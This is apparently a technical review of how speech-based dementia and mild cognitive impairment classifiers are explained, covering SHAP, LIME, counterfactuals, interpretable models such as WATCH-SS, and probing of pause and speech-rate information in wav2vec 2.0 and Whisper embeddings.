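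The choice of background sample can reverse the sign of a feature's share. In the logistic regression example, the pause share is +0.80 because people in the background sample pause for 20% of the time on average. If the sample came from a memory clinic where the average was 32%, the share would be −0.16, and pauses would appear to lower the patient's score even though the score itself was unchanged.

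Average pause time can differ widely between datasets. Zolnoori, Esmaeili and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechDETECT*, measured pauses in the training portions of two corpora. In the Pitt recordings, healthy speakers were silent for an average of 42% of the time and impaired speakers for 57%. In the English PREPARE recordings, the averages were 10% and 14%. A patient who was silent for 30% of the time would therefore pause less than the average healthy speaker in Pitt but more than twice as much as the average impaired speaker in PREPARE. Telling a clinician that a patient pauses "more than average" is of little use without specifying which speakers the average comes from.

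Some methods compare the patient with a reference value of zero for every feature. The speech rate share in the logistic regression example would then be −0.02 × 96 = −1.92. The patient's slow speech would seem to lower the score, because 96 words a minute is fast compared with zero. Chen and colleagues give a similar example in which two models make identical predictions, but the attribution for being male is 0 if the developers code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1.

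### Two measures of the same slowness

In the three-feature example, pause proportion alone raises the score by 0.20 and speech rate alone raises it by 0.15. Together they raise it by only 0.25, because someone who pauses more also says fewer words a minute. SHAP divides the overlapping credit between them. Leaving speech rate out of the calculation would raise pause proportion's share from 0.16 to 0.21.

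The shares of 0.16 and 0.11 both reflect slowness, so slowness contributed 0.27 to the score and pronouns contributed 0.07. A doctor who sees the three shares listed separately might think that they are three separate reasons for the score. Redundant measures can also change the ranking. If the developers replaced the two timing measures with four near-copies that split the 0.27 equally, each would get less than 0.07, and pronoun share would top the list even though slowness contributed almost four times as much. Developers can avoid this by grouping related measures and reporting one share for each group.

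Related features cause another problem when SHAP fills in missing values. The common "marginal" approach draws them from the background sample without considering the patient's other features. It might assign a background speech rate of 180 words a minute to a patient who is silent for half the recording. That patient would have to speak at 360 words a minute between pauses. The model has never been trained on such a speaker, so its score for one means little.

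The "conditional" approach draws the missing speech rate only from people who pause about as much as the patient. This keeps the combinations of features realistic, but a feature can get credit without affecting the score. If a model used only pause proportion, speech rate would still get a share of the credit because it helps predict how much someone pauses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two approaches a catch-22.

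Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional approaches depends on the purpose. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal approach for explaining a model and the conditional approach for studying relationships in the data. A clinician checking a score needs to know which features the program used, so the marginal approach is the better default, preferably with closely related features grouped together.

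### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one patient's score with a linear model. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the classifier on each copy and fits the linear model to the scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. With a transcript, the copies leave out different words, so the coefficients show which words the score depends on.

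LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a patient is silent for 60% of the recording and the score has levelled off near its maximum. Slightly more or less silence would hardly change the score, so LIME may give pauses little weight. SHAP would give them a large share of the score because it compares the patient with people who pause much less. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

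LIME is best suited to classifiers that work from transcripts, where a clinician can look at the words it highlights. SHAP is usually the better choice for a short list of measured features because its shares add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and don't guarantee this. Of the 13 speech studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, seven used SHAP and two used LIME, which gave inconsistent explanations for similar patients.

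A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result, such as "with fewer long pauses, the score would fall below the threshold". *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a rejected loan application, where the explanation describes what would have had to differ for the bank to approve it.

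In the logistic regression example, the patient's probability is 57%. If the threshold for flagging someone is 50%, reducing the pause proportion from 30% to just under 26.5% would bring the patient below it. But this calculation holds speech rate at 96 words a minute, although shorter pauses would also raise it. If the patient had said the same words with 2.2 seconds less silence, the pause proportion would be 27.3%, the speech rate 99.7 words a minute and the score just below the threshold.

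This is useful to a clinician because 2.2 seconds is short. In the earlier example, an interviewer's question created four seconds of false pause, which would be more than enough to explain the flag. Counterfactuals are therefore most helpful for scores near the threshold, where they show how easily the result could have changed. For a patient far above the threshold, a counterfactual might list many changes and be harder to interpret.

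A counterfactual also has to describe a change that could happen. *Detecting and explaining postpartum depression in real-time with generative artificial intelligence* (2025) gives an example where a model's output changes from an 84% probability of depression to a 52% probability of no depression. The changes behind this include better sleep and less irritability, but also a move from the 30–35 age group to the 35–40 group. *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes* (2026) describes a related difficulty in generating realistic changes to maps of brain connections, whose parts depend on one another, as pauses and speech rate do.

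Patients may also mistake a counterfactual for advice. Someone who practises speaking with fewer pauses might get a lower score, but their memory would be no better. Only one of the studies reviewed by Shankar and colleagues generated counterfactuals, so we have little evidence on how they work in this field.

### SHAP results from SpeechDETECT

The SpeechDETECT classifier uses only named measures of sound and timing. Zolnoori and colleagues chose the measures after reviewing 44 earlier studies. The software divides each recording into overlapping 50-millisecond slices to measure the voice, and uses WhisperX to time the words. The team trained it on 166 speakers from the Pitt corpus and tested it on another 71, all describing the Cookie Theft picture.

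The best version, a small neural network, had an AUC of 0.80 on the Pitt test speakers. Tested the same way, eGeMAPS reached 0.63 and ComParE 0.71. The team reports that SpeechDETECT flagged 28 of 34 impaired speakers and six of 36 healthy ones. On the shorter PREPARE recordings, its AUC was 0.70, about the same as for the other feature sets. The team applied SHAP only to the Pitt results, because PREPARE mixes four speaking tasks and differences between them could be mistaken for effects of impairment.

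Zolnoori and colleagues identify hesitation rate, the proportion of silence and movement in the higher resonances of the voice as the most informative features. They give the direction of effect for 29 leading features. Only nine of these describe the timing or amount of speech in terms a clinician could check with the recording, a transcript and a stopwatch. The table lists these nine, followed by three of the others.

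| Feature | Values that raise the score | The team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation rate | higher | difficulty retrieving words |
| Average pause length | higher | longer silences between phrases |
| Pause-length ratio | higher | more of the recording is silent |
| Variation in silence length | higher | uneven pause timing |
| Relative sentence duration | higher | slow delivery |
| Transformed phonation rate | higher | slower articulation |
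| Total length of speech | lower | shorter narratives |
| Syllable count | lower | fewer syllables |
| Words per utterance | lower | simpler sentences |
| Slope of changes in an MFCC | higher | less complex sound spectrum |
| Span of changes in spectral centroid | lower | less bright sound |
| Cepstral peak prominence | mixed | varies with vocal effort |

The directions for pauses match what most studies find in Alzheimer's disease, but the name "total length of speech" may mislead. This feature averaged about 0.48 for the impaired test speakers and 0.58 for the healthy ones. Their average pause ratios were 0.51 and 0.42, so the two numbers add up to about 1 in each group. The feature therefore appears to be the proportion of the recording that contains speech, or one minus the pause ratio. If so, "shorter narratives" is the wrong interpretation, and the impaired speakers' recordings were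 longer on average. The list would also be splitting the contribution of silence between two entries.

According to the SHAP results, a higher phonation rate raises the score. Yet phonation rate averaged 0.62 among the people the program flagged and at least 0.75 among those it cleared. SHAP can produce this pattern when features are closely related, but a mistake in labelling the direction would produce it too. A clinician who told a patient that a high phonation rate had raised their score might therefore have the direction wrong.

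It is also unclear which model the SHAP results describe. The best network took as inputs a smaller set of measures, which the team made by combining the named features through principal component analysis. SHAP can still assign credit to the original features if the software treats this step and the network as a single model, but the team doesn't mention the step when describing the SHAP analysis. Until the team clarifies this, the ranking is better evidence about which features are related to impairment in the Pitt corpus than about how the best network reached its scores.

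Most of the remaining features describe the spectrum, which is the distribution of sound energy across low and high frequencies. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarise its shape in each short slice of sound, on a scale based on human hearing. They vary with the speaker's voice, the vowel, the microphone and the room. Like the numbers in an embedding, they can't be checked by ear. Shankar and colleagues suggest that some MFCC patterns without clear clinical precedent could be new signs of disease that need further study. These patterns could also come from the recording conditions, and SHAP can't distinguish the two explanations.

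These features matter most when a clinician wants to understand a mistake. Zolnoori and colleagues compared the 28 impaired speakers the program caught with the six it missed. Hesitation rate did not differ clearly between the groups, while an MFCC measure differed more than any other feature they compared. The six healthy speakers the program wrongly flagged hesitated no more, on average, than those it correctly cleared. Hesitation rate therefore does little to explain these errors, though it may be important across the whole corpus.

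### What an attribution says about the patient

To calculate the share for pauses, SHAP changes the pause value given to the classifier and records how the score changes. Chen and colleagues (2022) stress that this differs from changing anything in the real world. The share therefore doesn't show why the patient paused. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

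*Multidimensional Prosodic and Semantic Coherence Modeling for Mandarin Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Li and Wu, 2026) draws conclusions about the brain from its model's weights. The classifier has one branch for prosody, one for sound patterns that stand in for words, and a graph branch that tracks how those patterns relate to one another. For each speaker, the model assigns the branches weights that add up to 1. Across 213 test recordings, the average weights were 0.716 for prosody, 0.191 for the sound patterns and 0.093 for the graph branch. Overall accuracy was 77.5%.

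Li and Wu write that the model gave very high weights to the frequency and rate of silent pauses. They interpret these pauses as "acoustic biomarkers of PFC cognitive overload", meaning signs of strain on the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and working memory.

The published weights don't support this interpretation, because 0.716 is the weight for the whole prosody branch and Li and Wu report no separate weight for pauses. They leave SHAP for future work. In one part of the paper they describe the branch's inputs as pauses, pitch, speech rate and energy, but in their methods they list energy, spectral measures and MFCCs. The network could still detect a pause as a drop in energy, but it could not have measured the longest pauses because Li and Wu removed silences longer than two seconds before the analysis.

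A large branch weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the score either. The weight multiplies a list of numbers, and if those numbers are small or later layers give them little weight, the branch may contribute little. Accuracy fell to 70.4% when Li and Wu removed the prosody branch and to 69.0% when they removed the graph branch, which had by far the smallest weight. The difference is only three recordings, and the team trained the reduced versions in a simpler way, but the result gives no reason to think that prosody mattered nearly eight times as much as the graph branch.

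The study also included no brain imaging. Wei and colleagues found an association between pauses and executive function in healthy adults, which makes a prefrontal explanation plausible, but the weights in Li and Wu's model add no evidence for it. Researchers could test the idea by recording brain activity while people with MCI describe a picture and checking whether prefrontal activity changes during the pauses that raise their scores.

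## Classifiers built from measures a clinician can read

Developers can base the score only on measures a clinician could confirm from the recording, such as how often a patient says "um" or falls silent, instead of using SHAP to explain a finished model. The measures that produce the score then also explain it. This restriction may reduce accuracy, and it helps only if each measure matches its name.

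### WATCH-SS, stage by stage

*WATCH-SS* (Pugh, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for detecting cognitive impairment in primary care. Five detectors search the recording and transcript for fillers, repeated words, wrong words, vague speech and silences. The software converts their findings into summary measures, which a classifier combines into a score.

The team used the ADReSS recordings, where transcribers had already marked most of these signs by hand, and could check the detectors against those marks. The table gives the results for the four detectors that work from the transcript. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that the transcribers had also marked, and recall is the share of marked utterances that the detector flagged.

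| Sign | How the detector finds it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | list of filler sounds | 94% | 94% |
| Repeated words | same word within the previous two | 56% | 96% |
| Wrong words | BERT rates the word as unlikely in its context | 5% | 72% |
| Vague speech | list of non-specific words | 3% | 88% |

The vague speech detector flagged about 220 of the 590 test utterances, but the transcribers had marked only seven of those as vague. Detectors that used GPT-4o, a large language model, doubled the precision for wrong words and vague speech, though only to 11% and 6%, and did worse than the simple methods on fillers and repetitions. The silence detector agreed best with the transcribers when it counted only silences of at least 1.95 seconds, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still only 35%. Pugh and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement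 to the transcribers' marks, which can be inconsistent and follow no fixed minimum length for a pause.

The detectors return each flagged word with its position in the transcript and each silence with its start and end times, so a clinician can check a supposed repetition by reading it in its sentence, or a supposed delay by playing it back.

The summary measures include fillers per word, repetitions per word and the ratio of long to short silences, with 0.3 seconds as the cutoff. These measures look simple, but a clinician could easily misinterpret them. The measure of silence divides total silence by the patient's speaking time. For the speaker in the 60-second example, with 18 seconds of silence and 42 of speech, it would be 0.43, although pauses take up 30% of the full 60 seconds. The software's silence count also includes gaps as short as 10 milliseconds, some of which fall inside words.

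The final classifier adds up many decision trees, which Pugh and colleagues limited to one split each. One tree might raise or lower the score depending only on whether the filler rate is above some value. Because no tree combines two measures, adding up the trees for each measure gives its exact contribution to the log-odds. The order of adding features makes no difference, so there is no need to average over orders as SHAP does.

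WATCH-SS had an AUC of 0.95 on its training data and 0.80 on the ADReSS test speakers (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.90). On recordings of 24 real clinic visits, half of them with patients whose medical records mentioned cognitive impairment or dementia, the AUC fell to 0.63. The interval, 0.43 to 0.83, includes 0.5, the level of chance. The F1 score of 31.6% implies that the program caught three of the 12 impaired patients and wrongly flagged four of the others. Patients mostly spoke in short fragments during these visits, and Pugh and colleagues suggest that doctors add an open question such as "Describe your typical day". All these results used human transcripts, so speech recognition errors could lower them further.

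### An earlier design for the telephone

Chandler, Diaz-Asper and colleagues (2023), in *An explainable machine learning model of cognitive decline derived from speech*, tried to separate three groups: 29 healthy older people, 32 with MCI that affected memory and 30 with Alzheimer's disease. Each person answered questions in a recorded telephone call. According to Healio's *Machine learning model most accurately predicts levels of cognitive impairment* (2023), which covers the team's conference poster, the call took 20 minutes and included a telephone cognitive test, a minute of naming animals and questions about the person's past.

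The classifier was an ensemble of decision trees that used measures of words, grammar, meaning and sound. It put 75% of people in the right group (healthy, MCI or Alzheimer's disease), compared with 35% for always guessing the largest group. With 91 people, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Accuracy was 80% for telling healthy people from those with MCI and 88% for telling healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease. Healio gives three-group accuracies of 55% for the MMSE, 49.5% for clinicians and 45% for the telephone test. The comparison probably favours the classifier because it was built to separate these groups.

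Chandler and colleagues also built a dashboard for examining the results, so they treated the presentation of a score as part of the design. But if the ensemble's trees combine several measures, the effect of a long pause may depend on vocabulary and grammar, and the dashboard has to summarise those interactions. WATCH-SS avoids this problem by using single-split trees, which exclude interactions even where they might be informative.

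### A readable layer inside a neural network

A bottleneck network is a neural network that reduces speech to a small set of named quantities and computes the score from those alone. *An Exploration of Interpretable Deep Learning Models* (Leschly, Roesler and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to speech from 90 US veterans with MCI and 91 without. Participants described up to five health problems that bothered them and how these affected daily life.

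BERT turned the transcript of each answer into 768 numbers, and wav2vec 2.0 turned the first minute of audio into another 768. Further layers condensed these into a bottleneck of 13 symptom areas, including pain, gait, cognition, sleep, fatigue and tremor. None of the 13 describes pauses or speech rate. The network's explanation is therefore about the symptoms patients reported, which a doctor could learn by listening to the answer.

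During training, the network had to predict both the diagnosis and the symptoms. The team balanced the two aims with a weight, w:

total error = w × diagnosis error + (1 − w) × symptom error

The AUC was highest, at 0.62, with w at 0.9. Classifiers that used named speech and text measures on the same answers reached at most 0.56. With w at 1, where training gave no weight to matching the symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.455, below chance. Leschly and colleagues take this drop as a sign that learning the symptoms helps. But logistic regression on the same embeddings, with no bottleneck, reached 0.58. The other results for w = 1 also suggest that the network put nearly everyone in one class, so the training may have failed at that setting.

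An AUC of 0.62 is too low for screening. The same company earlier reached 0.75 with these participants, using 13 measures from speech and video across a wider set of tasks. The choice of task seems to have mattered more here than whether the classifier used a neural network or named measures.

### Tracking pauses word by word

A person's mean pause length doesn't show when the pauses occurred. Someone who names animals quickly at first and then slows down could have the same mean as someone who hesitates throughout. In *CCMAN*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) designed a neural network that follows pauses from one word to the next. They recorded 843 people (498 healthy, 245 with MCI and 100 with dementia) answering 14 questions from an on-screen interviewer. They first trained the network on 12 of the questions, then adapted it to the two verbal fluency tests, which asked for animals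 and for words beginning with P.

For each word, the network receives four numbers about the pause between words: its length, the logarithm of one plus its length, whether it exceeded half a second, and how much it differed from the previous pause. It also receives embeddings of the word's meaning and sound, six measures of language, and the change in meaning from the previous word. Further layers process the words in order and condense them into one summary. A classifier then produces the result from this summary, the variance of the pauses, and two statistics on changes in meaning.

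On the animal test, the network's F1 score, averaged equally over the classes, was 0.81 for separating healthy from impaired people and 0.59 for separating all three groups. A conventional model given only the pause measures scored 0.65 and 0.39 on the same tasks. Pauses lengthened over the minute in every group, as expected when people run out of easy animals. The average slope was 0.68 for healthy people, 0.80 for MCI and 1.09 for dementia.

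Pahar and colleagues present pause variance and pause slope as interpretable signs of decline. These measures describe the groups but don't explain the network's scores, because the team calculated them from the word times and would have found the same group differences whatever the network used. In the version they analysed, only four of the 1,380 numbers for each word described pauses, and the team didn't test the network without those four. CCMAN has no bottleneck either, because the embeddings reach the classifier alongside the readable measures.

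The pause measures also depend on the speech recogniser. On the fluency recordings, NVIDIA's NeMo returned 12% fewer words than Whisper for healthy people, 17% fewer for people with MCI and 21% fewer for people with dementia. Some of Whisper's extra words may be errors, but missed words lengthen the measured pauses. Changing the recogniser could therefore change the apparent difference in pause length between the groups.

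### The cost in accuracy

Comparisons between separate studies can make readable models look much worse than they are. *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker* (2025) cites accuracies of 71.3% for conventional acoustic measures, 81.9% for acoustic and linguistic measures together, and 89.6% for neural networks that read transcripts, but these figures come from different studies with different inputs. A fair comparison uses the same speakers and kind of input, as in each row below.

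| Speakers and input | AUC with named measures | AUC with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| PREPARE, sound | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| PREPARE, transcripts | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| ADReSS, human transcripts | 0.888 | 0.899 |
| ADReSS, automatic transcripts | 0.865 | 0.837 |
| Veterans, sound and transcripts | 0.55 | 0.58 without a bottleneck, 0.62 with one |

The PREPARE figures come from Zolnoori and colleagues, who compared the models before building SpeechCARE. The ADReSS figures come from a study by Heitz and colleagues that Shankar and colleagues include in their review. In ADReSS, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) with named measures almost matched BERT on human transcripts and did better than BERT on automatic ones, perhaps because totals and averages are affected less by a few misrecognised words. ADReSS has only 156 people, so neither difference is reliable.

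For PREPARE, Zolnoori and colleagues also report a version of the F1 score that equals accuracy when each person belongs to only one class. On this measure the networks scored four points higher for both kinds of input: 66% against 62% for sound, and 67% against 63% for transcripts. Four points is about 13 people in the validation set, and the sound network's accuracy had a spread of 2.3 points either way. Calling everyone healthy would be right about 55% of the time. The networks were much better at ranking people from transcripts, but they labelled few more of them correctly.

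Many of the thousands of named measures in the PREPARE sound model are not readable, however, and accuracy with the shorter eGeMAPS list was only 57%. A model limited to the few dozen measures that a clinician could check might be even less accurate. But *CAtCh* (2025) found that interpretable acoustic measures related to emotion outperformed features from BERT. Because that comparison is between sound and words, it doesn't isolate the effect of readability, but it shows that a neural network isn't always the better choice.

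### Whether the gap justifies an opaque model

Even a small gap in AUC changes how many impaired patients a screening program finds. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 200 of them impaired, and accepts 160 false alarms. If scores in each group form bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.80 would detect about 127 of the impaired patients, and one with an AUC of 0.84 would detect about 143. With the transcript AUCs of 0.70 and 0.83, the models would detect about 92 and 139. A supporter of the opaque model can reasonably ask how a readable explanation helps the patients the readable model misses.

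Supporters of readable models answer that clinicians must be able to trace a decision. *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI* cites an earlier survey, which argued that opaque classifiers are often more accurate overall but lack the traceability that clinical trust, regulatory approval and professional accountability require. Shankar and colleagues add that opacity makes it harder to find the source of an error or identify patients for whom a model is unreliable. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, such concerns have limited the use of neural networks in clinics despite their better performance.

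The disagreement is partly about whether clinicians would use the readable measures to correct the score. In screening, they would mostly look at the explanations for people the program had flagged. They could rule out some false alarms this way, but they would rarely find a patient the program had wrongly cleared. If every flag leads to the same short cognitive test, a false alarm does little harm, and the more accurate model is the better choice even if nobody can read it. The readable model is easier to justify where a doctor would act on particular measures, or where the accuracy gap is as small as it was on ADReSS.

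Readable models may be no safer than opaque ones in new settings. WATCH-SS did much worse in clinic visits than on picture descriptions, whereas the Whisper model that Colonel and colleagues trained in New York did almost as well in Chicago. These tests differed in too many ways to show that opaque models are better in general, so a clinic would need to compare both kinds on its own recordings.

### How readable measures can mislead

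A detector may be wrong and still make the at-risk score more accurate. The word list for vague speech in WATCH-SS rarely agreed with the transcribers, but people with dementia might still use the listed words more often. If so, counting those words could help the classifier, though an explanation that cited "vague speech" would be wrong. "Used 14 words from the non-specific list" would be accurate, and a clinician could decide whether the patient had been vague.

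Feature names can also imply more than the developers measured. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* (Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.858 on picture descriptions from the Pitt corpus. Its logistic regression has only eight active features. Three are counts or rates of pauses, nouns and adverbs, and the other five are directions in a text embedding. After training, the team named these directions by looking at typical words and at correlations with other measures.

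The coefficients are puzzling. Pause rate has a coefficient of −0.30, while the direction named "Drift and Hesitation" has one of +0.22. If positive values indicate dementia, more pauses lower the predicted risk, and so does more "Over-detailed Narration". If positive values indicate health, more hesitation lowers it. Correlated features can produce such reversals. "Drift and Hesitation" rises with pause rate, so one term may correct for the other. A clinician could read all eight terms and still be unable to give a patient a sensible explanation of the score.

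In a bottleneck network, the named layer can carry hidden information. For example, if one unit is meant to report pause proportion and two patients each pause for 30% of the time, the network might output 30.1% for the patient recorded on a noisy tape and 29.9% for the other. A clinician would see 30% for both, but later layers could use the difference to identify the noisy tape, which would help the network classify the training data if most patients in it were on noisy tapes. The risk grows when training puts little weight on matching the named quantities. Leschly and colleagues' best network used a weight of only 0.1, and they don't report how accurately its 13 units predicted the symptoms.

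One remedy is to train the later layers on the true measurements instead of the network's estimates, so they never learn to use the small differences. Leschly and colleagues plan to try this kind of independent training. *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* (2026), which covers depression and dysarthria (a disorder of speech control), instead uses a deliberately simple final classifier. Such a classifier is less able to use hidden patterns, but it can still use a consistent difference like the one between the two tapes.

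Finally, a measure may be accurate and faithful but irrelevant to the patient. Pain had the largest average effect in the veterans' network, yet someone who talks about a painful knee may just have arthritis. Pugh and colleagues list stuttering among the causes of repeated words. A doctor who knows that a patient has always stuttered could subtract repetition's contribution from the WATCH-SS score and check whether the patient would still be above the threshold. Stuttering can also add fillers and silences, so the doctor might have to subtract those too, leaving little of the score.

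## Finding pause and rate information inside neural speech models

A classifier that works from embeddings has no separate input for pause proportion or speech rate. Pauses may still have contributed to a patient's high score, but there is no coefficient or decision tree to show this. Researchers have investigated whether pauses affect scores by predicting pauses from the embeddings, matching the embeddings to named measures, editing the pauses in the input, and mapping which moments of a recording changed the score. These methods support very different claims, and few can link pauses to one patient's score.

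### From sound to layers of embeddings

wav2vec 2.0 takes in sound as 16,000 numbers a second. Shah and Chen (2021), in *What all do audio transformer models hear?*, describe how seven convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring values, condense the sound into one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. Twelve transformer layers then revise the lists in turn, using attention, a mechanism that mixes information from other moments of the recording into each one. Each transformer layer outputs 768 numbers per 20 milliseconds, so a 30-second clip yields about 1,500 lists at every layer.

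wav2vec 2.0 learns, without transcripts, to distinguish the hidden parts of a recording from several wrong candidates. HuBERT has the same architecture but learns to predict which cluster of similar sounds a hidden stretch belongs to. Whisper learns to transcribe speech from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Its encoder produces the embeddings and its decoder writes the words. None of these tasks requires the network to output pause lengths, but a network will predict a hidden stretch better if its embeddings register that the speaker has stopped.

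A classifier usually needs one list of numbers per recording, so developers average the model's embeddings over time, as in *Classifying Dementia in the Presence of Depression* (2023), which used wav2vec 2.0. The average can preserve some information about pauses. If one number in the embedding were 1 during silence and 0 during speech, its average would be the proportion of the recording spent in silence. But one five-second pause and ten half-second pauses would give the same average. Attention layers can keep this difference by making the embedding of a silent moment also reflect how long the surrounding silence lasts.

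The best layer for detecting Alzheimer's disease differs between models. *A Dual-Stage Time-Context Network for Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2025) reports the highest accuracy around layers 6–10 for Whisper, 7–8 for wav2vec 2.0 and 10–12 for HuBERT. Developers can use these results to choose a layer, but not to determine whether the useful information in it concerns pauses, voice quality or words.

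### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a known property from embeddings. To probe for pause proportion, a researcher measures it in a few hundred recordings, runs them through the unmodified speech model, and saves each recording's average embedding from each layer. The researcher then fits a linear regression for each layer to predict pause proportion from the 768 numbers in the embedding. If the regression also predicts well for new speakers, that layer contains information about pausing.

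The probe has to be tested on speakers who were not in its training data, because it could otherwise identify a speaker by voice and output that person's usual value. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) did this, and also used a small, untuned probe so that the results would depend mainly on the embeddings.

Shah and Chen probed every layer of wav2vec 2.0 for 12 measures of fluency, including speaking rate, articulation rate, and the number and average length of silences longer than 145 milliseconds. When people read aloud, the probes predicted these measures best from the middle layers. They predicted simpler properties, such as pitch and total duration, best from the first two layers. The study supports the idea that speech models represent pauses and rate. However, the speakers were not patients, and reading aloud involves little searching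 for words, so a developer would need to repeat the study on picture descriptions from older people.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 for the boundaries between speech sounds. They did not probe for pauses or speech rate, but boundaries are relevant to rate because faster speech has more of them per second. Probes on every layer of both models found boundaries to within 20 milliseconds, with F1 scores of about 0.73–0.79. The identity of each sound was easier to detect in some layers than others, and HuBERT's ninth layer did best. Information that could help estimate speech rate therefore seems to be available throughout both networks.

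#### Checking the probe with a control task

A powerful probe may succeed by learning much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in a vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. The table shows their results for identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the embeddings of ELMo, a text model.

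| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the embeddings contain. Shah and Chen used a three-layer network and compared it with a probe trained on random vectors. Beating random vectors shows that the embeddings contain the information in some form, but not that a simple classifier could easily use it. Tanibata and colleagues addressed this by repeating their speech-sound test with a linear probe, which gave the same best layers for HuBERT.

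For a continuous measure such as pause proportion, the researcher can shuffle the values among the recordings, train the probe again and compare the errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffling ten times and calculates:

error reduction = 1 − (probe error ÷ average error after shuffling)

If the probe is wrong by 4 percentage points on average and the shuffled versions by 10, the error reduction is 0.6. A value of 0 means the probe does no better than it would with shuffled data, and 1 means it makes no errors.

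#### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the classifier uses pauses. Suppose an invented embedding has only two numbers, x and y, and a probe predicts pause proportion, in per cent, as:

20 + 10 × (0.6x + 0.8y)

For a patient with x = 2 and y = 1, this gives 40%. Two classifiers use the same embedding:

Classifier A: log-odds = −0.15 + 0.8x − 0.6y

Classifier B: log-odds = −1.15 + 0.6x + 0.8y

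Both give this patient log-odds of 0.85, or a score of 70%. To remove the pause information, the researcher calculates how far the embedding extends in the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8). That distance is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the embedding leaves x = 0.8 and y = −0.6.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pause proportion predicted by the probe | 40% | 20% |
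| Score from classifier A | 70% | 70% |
| Score from classifier B | 70% | 24% |

After the removal, the probe would predict 20% for every patient. Classifier A's score wouldn't change, because it never used the pause information, but classifier B's score depended heavily on it. The probe originally gave the same result for both classifiers.

The effect of removing pause information is harder to interpret in a real embedding. Some of it may survive in a form that a linear probe misses, so an unchanged score doesn't completely rule out that the classifier uses pauses. A changed score may also make pauses look more important than they are, because the removed direction probably also carries information about slow speech or age. Researchers should at least check that removing random directions has less effect.

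An alternative is activation patching, which swaps internal values instead of deleting them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes copying values from a sound classifier's run on one recording into its run on another, then checking whether the predicted label changes to "vacuum cleaner". A researcher could do the same with recordings of a patient who pauses often and one who rarely pauses, though the swapped values would also reflect other differences between the recordings.

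Some researchers probe for the diagnosis itself. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026) trained linear probes on the layers of a text model to separate transcripts of people with dementia from those of controls. A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain signs of dementia, but not whether those signs are pauses, vocabulary or something else.

A developer with a good probe can tell a clinician that the model's embeddings contain information about pausing. If removing that information also lowers scores, the developer can also say that the classifier depends on it or on something closely related. To say anything about a particular patient, the developer would have to remove the information from the embeddings of that patient's recording and see how the score changes.

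### Matching influential numbers to named measures

Researchers can also begin with the embedding dimensions that affect the score most and look for named measures that rise and fall with them. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech*, after comparing 15 speech models and three text models. They used PREPARE recordings of 1,189 English speakers, of whom 703 were healthy, 81 had MCI and 405 had Alzheimer's disease.

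The team left each pretrained model unchanged and averaged its embeddings over time. A small network then used this average, with the speaker's age and sex, to assign the speaker to one of the three groups. The team repeated the test on five random divisions of the data, and the table gives the average results for the three text models and some of the speech models.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUC |
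|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | sound | 73.1% | 0.802 |
| WavLM-large | sound | 69.4% | 0.776 |
| HuBERT-base | sound | 68.3% | 0.752 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | sound | 62.2% | 0.720 |
| BERT | words | 65.7% | 0.719 |
| BERT | words and pause marks | 66.2% | 0.726 |
| BioBERT | words | 61.2% | 0.720 |
| BioBERT | words and pause marks | 64.8% | 0.729 |
| BioClinicalBERT | words | 62.6% | 0.713 |
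| BioClinicalBERT | words and pause marks | 65.0% | 0.712 |

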